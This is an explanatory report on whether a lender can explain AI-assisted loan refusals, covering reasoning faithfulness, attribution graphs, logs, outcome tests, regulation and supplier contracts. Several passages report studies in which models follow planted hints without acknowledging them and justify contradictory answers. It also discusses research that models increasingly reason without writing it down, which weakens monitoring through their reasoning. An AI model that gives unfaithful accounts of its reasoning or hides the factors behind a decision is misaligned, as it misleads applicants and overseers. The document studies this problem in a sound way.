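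Young ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

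| Hint added to the question | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

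The remaining hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place, rarely changed an answer, and the judge did not assess it.

A loan applicant's file at the lender could easily contain an opinion like the professor's. For example, a branch manager might add a note that the applicant seems unreliable. Going by these results, the note could change the recommendation without appearing in the assistant's reasoning.

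The percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures fidelity. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the 2025 one. Young suggests that the scores differ because the newer hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may also have changed. If a supplier quotes a fidelity rate, the lender should ask how the supplier measured it.

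The text that an officer sees may be much less informative than the model's reasoning. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Customers often cannot read the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic can supply the full text, a summary written by a model or nothing, and for some of its models the default is nothing.

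Models also give misleading accounts of their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For the lender, such a pair might be "Is applicant A a greater risk than B?" and "Is B a greater risk than A?" Models sometimes answered "no" to both questions and justified each answer with a different argument. Either argument could look sound by itself, so an officer reading one memo at a time would miss the contradiction. A validator could find it by asking both questions.

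*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues from tests that a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will answer when some details change, which is close to what the lender needs. But in one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white person who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation gave occupation as the main factor. When the person was instead Black and divorced, with the same occupation, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. One example does not show how common such failures are, but a refusal letter based on an explanation like this could hide unlawful discrimination.

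Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on model-generated text could both increase models' control over their written reasoning.

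Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for fidelity, but still conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction leads to more unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their outputs. A current model can probably reach a loan recommendation without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may omit the facts that decided the recommendation.

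The lender should still keep the reasoning where it can, because any text that cites the applicant's nationality as a ground for refusal would expose a serious fault. Text that doesn't mention nationality is little evidence that it played no part in the decision.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which partly map the steps between a prompt and an output. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

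A language model's neurons, its small computing units, are hard to interpret because each one tends to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable idea, such as Texas. For each prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They then drew a graph whose points are features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature affects others, removed the unimportant parts, and grouped related features by hand.

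In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

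This is much better evidence than the model's own account because the researchers changed a supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Even if the same share held for the lender's 40-page files, about 9,000 of its 12,000 refusals a year would have no useful graph.

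Anthropic (2025) later released free software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. If the lender ran such a model itself, specialists could use the software to investigate a suspected fault, such as features related to nationality affecting recommendations. They could not do this with a model whose weights the supplier keeps secret.

### What to ask for instead

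The lender cannot safely base its refusal letters on the assistant's own account of its output or on attribution graphs. It can ask for other evidence and controls, as long as nobody mistakes them for an explanation of that output.

The assistant could cite a source for every claim. If its memo linked the £18,000 to page 3 of the credit file, the officer could open that page and see that the total included the car loan. A citation helps the officer check whether a claim is true, but does not show that the claim affected the recommendation. The assistant might cite ten accurate facts and still have recommended refusal because of the branch manager's note. The validator should check a sample of citations against their sources and look for important documents that were left out of the memos.

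A log of the agent's steps records which files it opened, which searches it ran and what it got back. Suppose a bank statement shows the applicant's final car payment. If the log shows that the agent never opened the statement, the lender knows that the recommendation did not take it into account. If the agent did open it, the log is less informative, because it does not show which facts affected the recommendation.

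Many logs are incomplete. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot point out that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings. Companies may also omit thresholds and any later processing of the output. Suppliers update and replace the models they host, so a system that the lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If the log lacks these details, the lender may be unable to tell which version of the system produced a disputed recommendation.

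Outcome tests measure how well the system works over many cases. The lender could take 500 past applications for which a careful review has established the right decision, run the assistant several times on each, and compare the error rates for different groups of applicants. These rates would help the lender decide whether to use the assistant but would not explain any particular refusal.

Changing a fact in one applicant's file comes closer to an explanation. Suppose the validator changes the applicant's debts from £18,000 to £12,000 wherever the figure appears, and refusals fall from 83 in 100 runs to 12. The debts clearly affected the recommendation, and the lender has something like a counterfactual explanation. The validator could also test the effect of removing the branch manager's note. But these tests cover only the facts that someone thinks to change, and the lender has to repeat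 the runs because one changed answer could be chance.

The lender could also use the assistant only to extract figures from documents, as it might use a network that reads payslips, and make the decision with its readable points score. Young describes a related method in which a language model translates a question into program code, which a computer then runs. The code shows exactly how the computer got the answer, but the model may have translated the question wrongly.

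If the lender uses a language model to write its refusal letters, the lender should give the model the reasons from the score. Software can then check that each letter contains the right reasons and figures and no others.

A person could also take responsibility for the decision. If an officer studies the file, decides and records the reasons before reading the memo, the lender can truthfully put those reasons in the letter. They explain the officer's decision but not the assistant's recommendation. An officer who only signs the memo adds no reasons. Reviewing 12,000 refusals a year at 15 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, and the lender would also have to include some approvals so that officers could not guess what the assistant had recommended.

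### When the supplier holds the evidence

Lenders can have the same trouble with an ordinary credit score if they buy it from a supplier that keeps the formula secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half of the respondents to the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on third-party models. The firms assessed themselves, so the true proportion could be higher, and it may have changed since 2024.

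Supervisors generally expect a firm to meet the same requirements for a model regardless of who built it. Under Singapore's October 2026 guidelines, firms are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). But supervisors disagree about what to do when a firm cannot get full information.

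Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that firms may have to validate a third-party model using the best available information. The US guidance that applied until April 2026 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the output with another model or source) for such models. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has much stricter standards, under which a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

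Taken literally, the UAE rule would exclude every large language model, since Lindsey and colleagues say the mechanisms behind these models' abilities are mostly unknown, even to researchers like themselves. Supervisors could make the rule workable by reading "fully" as requiring only enough knowledge to say when the model is reliable and when it is likely to fail. The rule still gives firms a strong reason to demand information from suppliers.

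The Japanese approach is more practical, but a secretive supplier could leave a bank with very little to check. "Available" should therefore include information that the bank could have obtained by negotiating a better contract or choosing another supplier. If important information is still missing, the bank should restrict the model to less important uses.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models reduces the problem somewhat. The code is voluntary, and its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form where providers record the model's version, design, intended and prohibited uses, licence, training process, types of training data, and use of computing power and energy. Some of this information is for companies that build the model into their own systems. The rest is for national authorities or the AI Office, the European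 Commission's body for overseeing such models.

A lender that built its own assistant on the model could therefore get some of this information from the provider, while one that bought a finished assistant might have to ask its supplier. The lender could learn from the form that the provider never intended the model for credit decisions, but the form describes the model in general, so the lender could not use it to explain why the assistant recommended a particular refusal.

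The code also covers reporting on how well developers can monitor a model's reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). These reports go to the AI Office, so a lender could not count on seeing them.

The lender has to secure the rest by contract, because the law still requires it to answer the applicant. Its contract should provide for:

- a log of every recommendation, including the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds and later processing, which the supplier keeps for as long as applicants can bring a challenge
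- the main reasons for each refusal if the product is a credit score, with the values behind them and the comparison group
- the supplier's test results, with the method and the version it tested
- permission for the lender, an independent validator and regulators to test the system with altered applications, which a ban on reverse engineering might otherwise prevent
- 60 days' notice of any change to the model, with the old version still available while the lender repeats its tests
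- help with disputed decisions within a fixed time, such as five working days, so that the lender can meet its own deadlines
- matching commitments from any company whose model the supplier uses
- access to the logs and, if possible, the old version after the contract ends.

A small lender may be unable to get these terms from a large provider that offers all its customers the same contract. It could look for a supplier that uses a model with public weights, so that it could keep a copy of the exact version it tested. If no supplier will provide usable logs or allow testing, the lender could still use the assistant to sort documents or draft routine replies for staff to check, but should not use it to recommend refusals.
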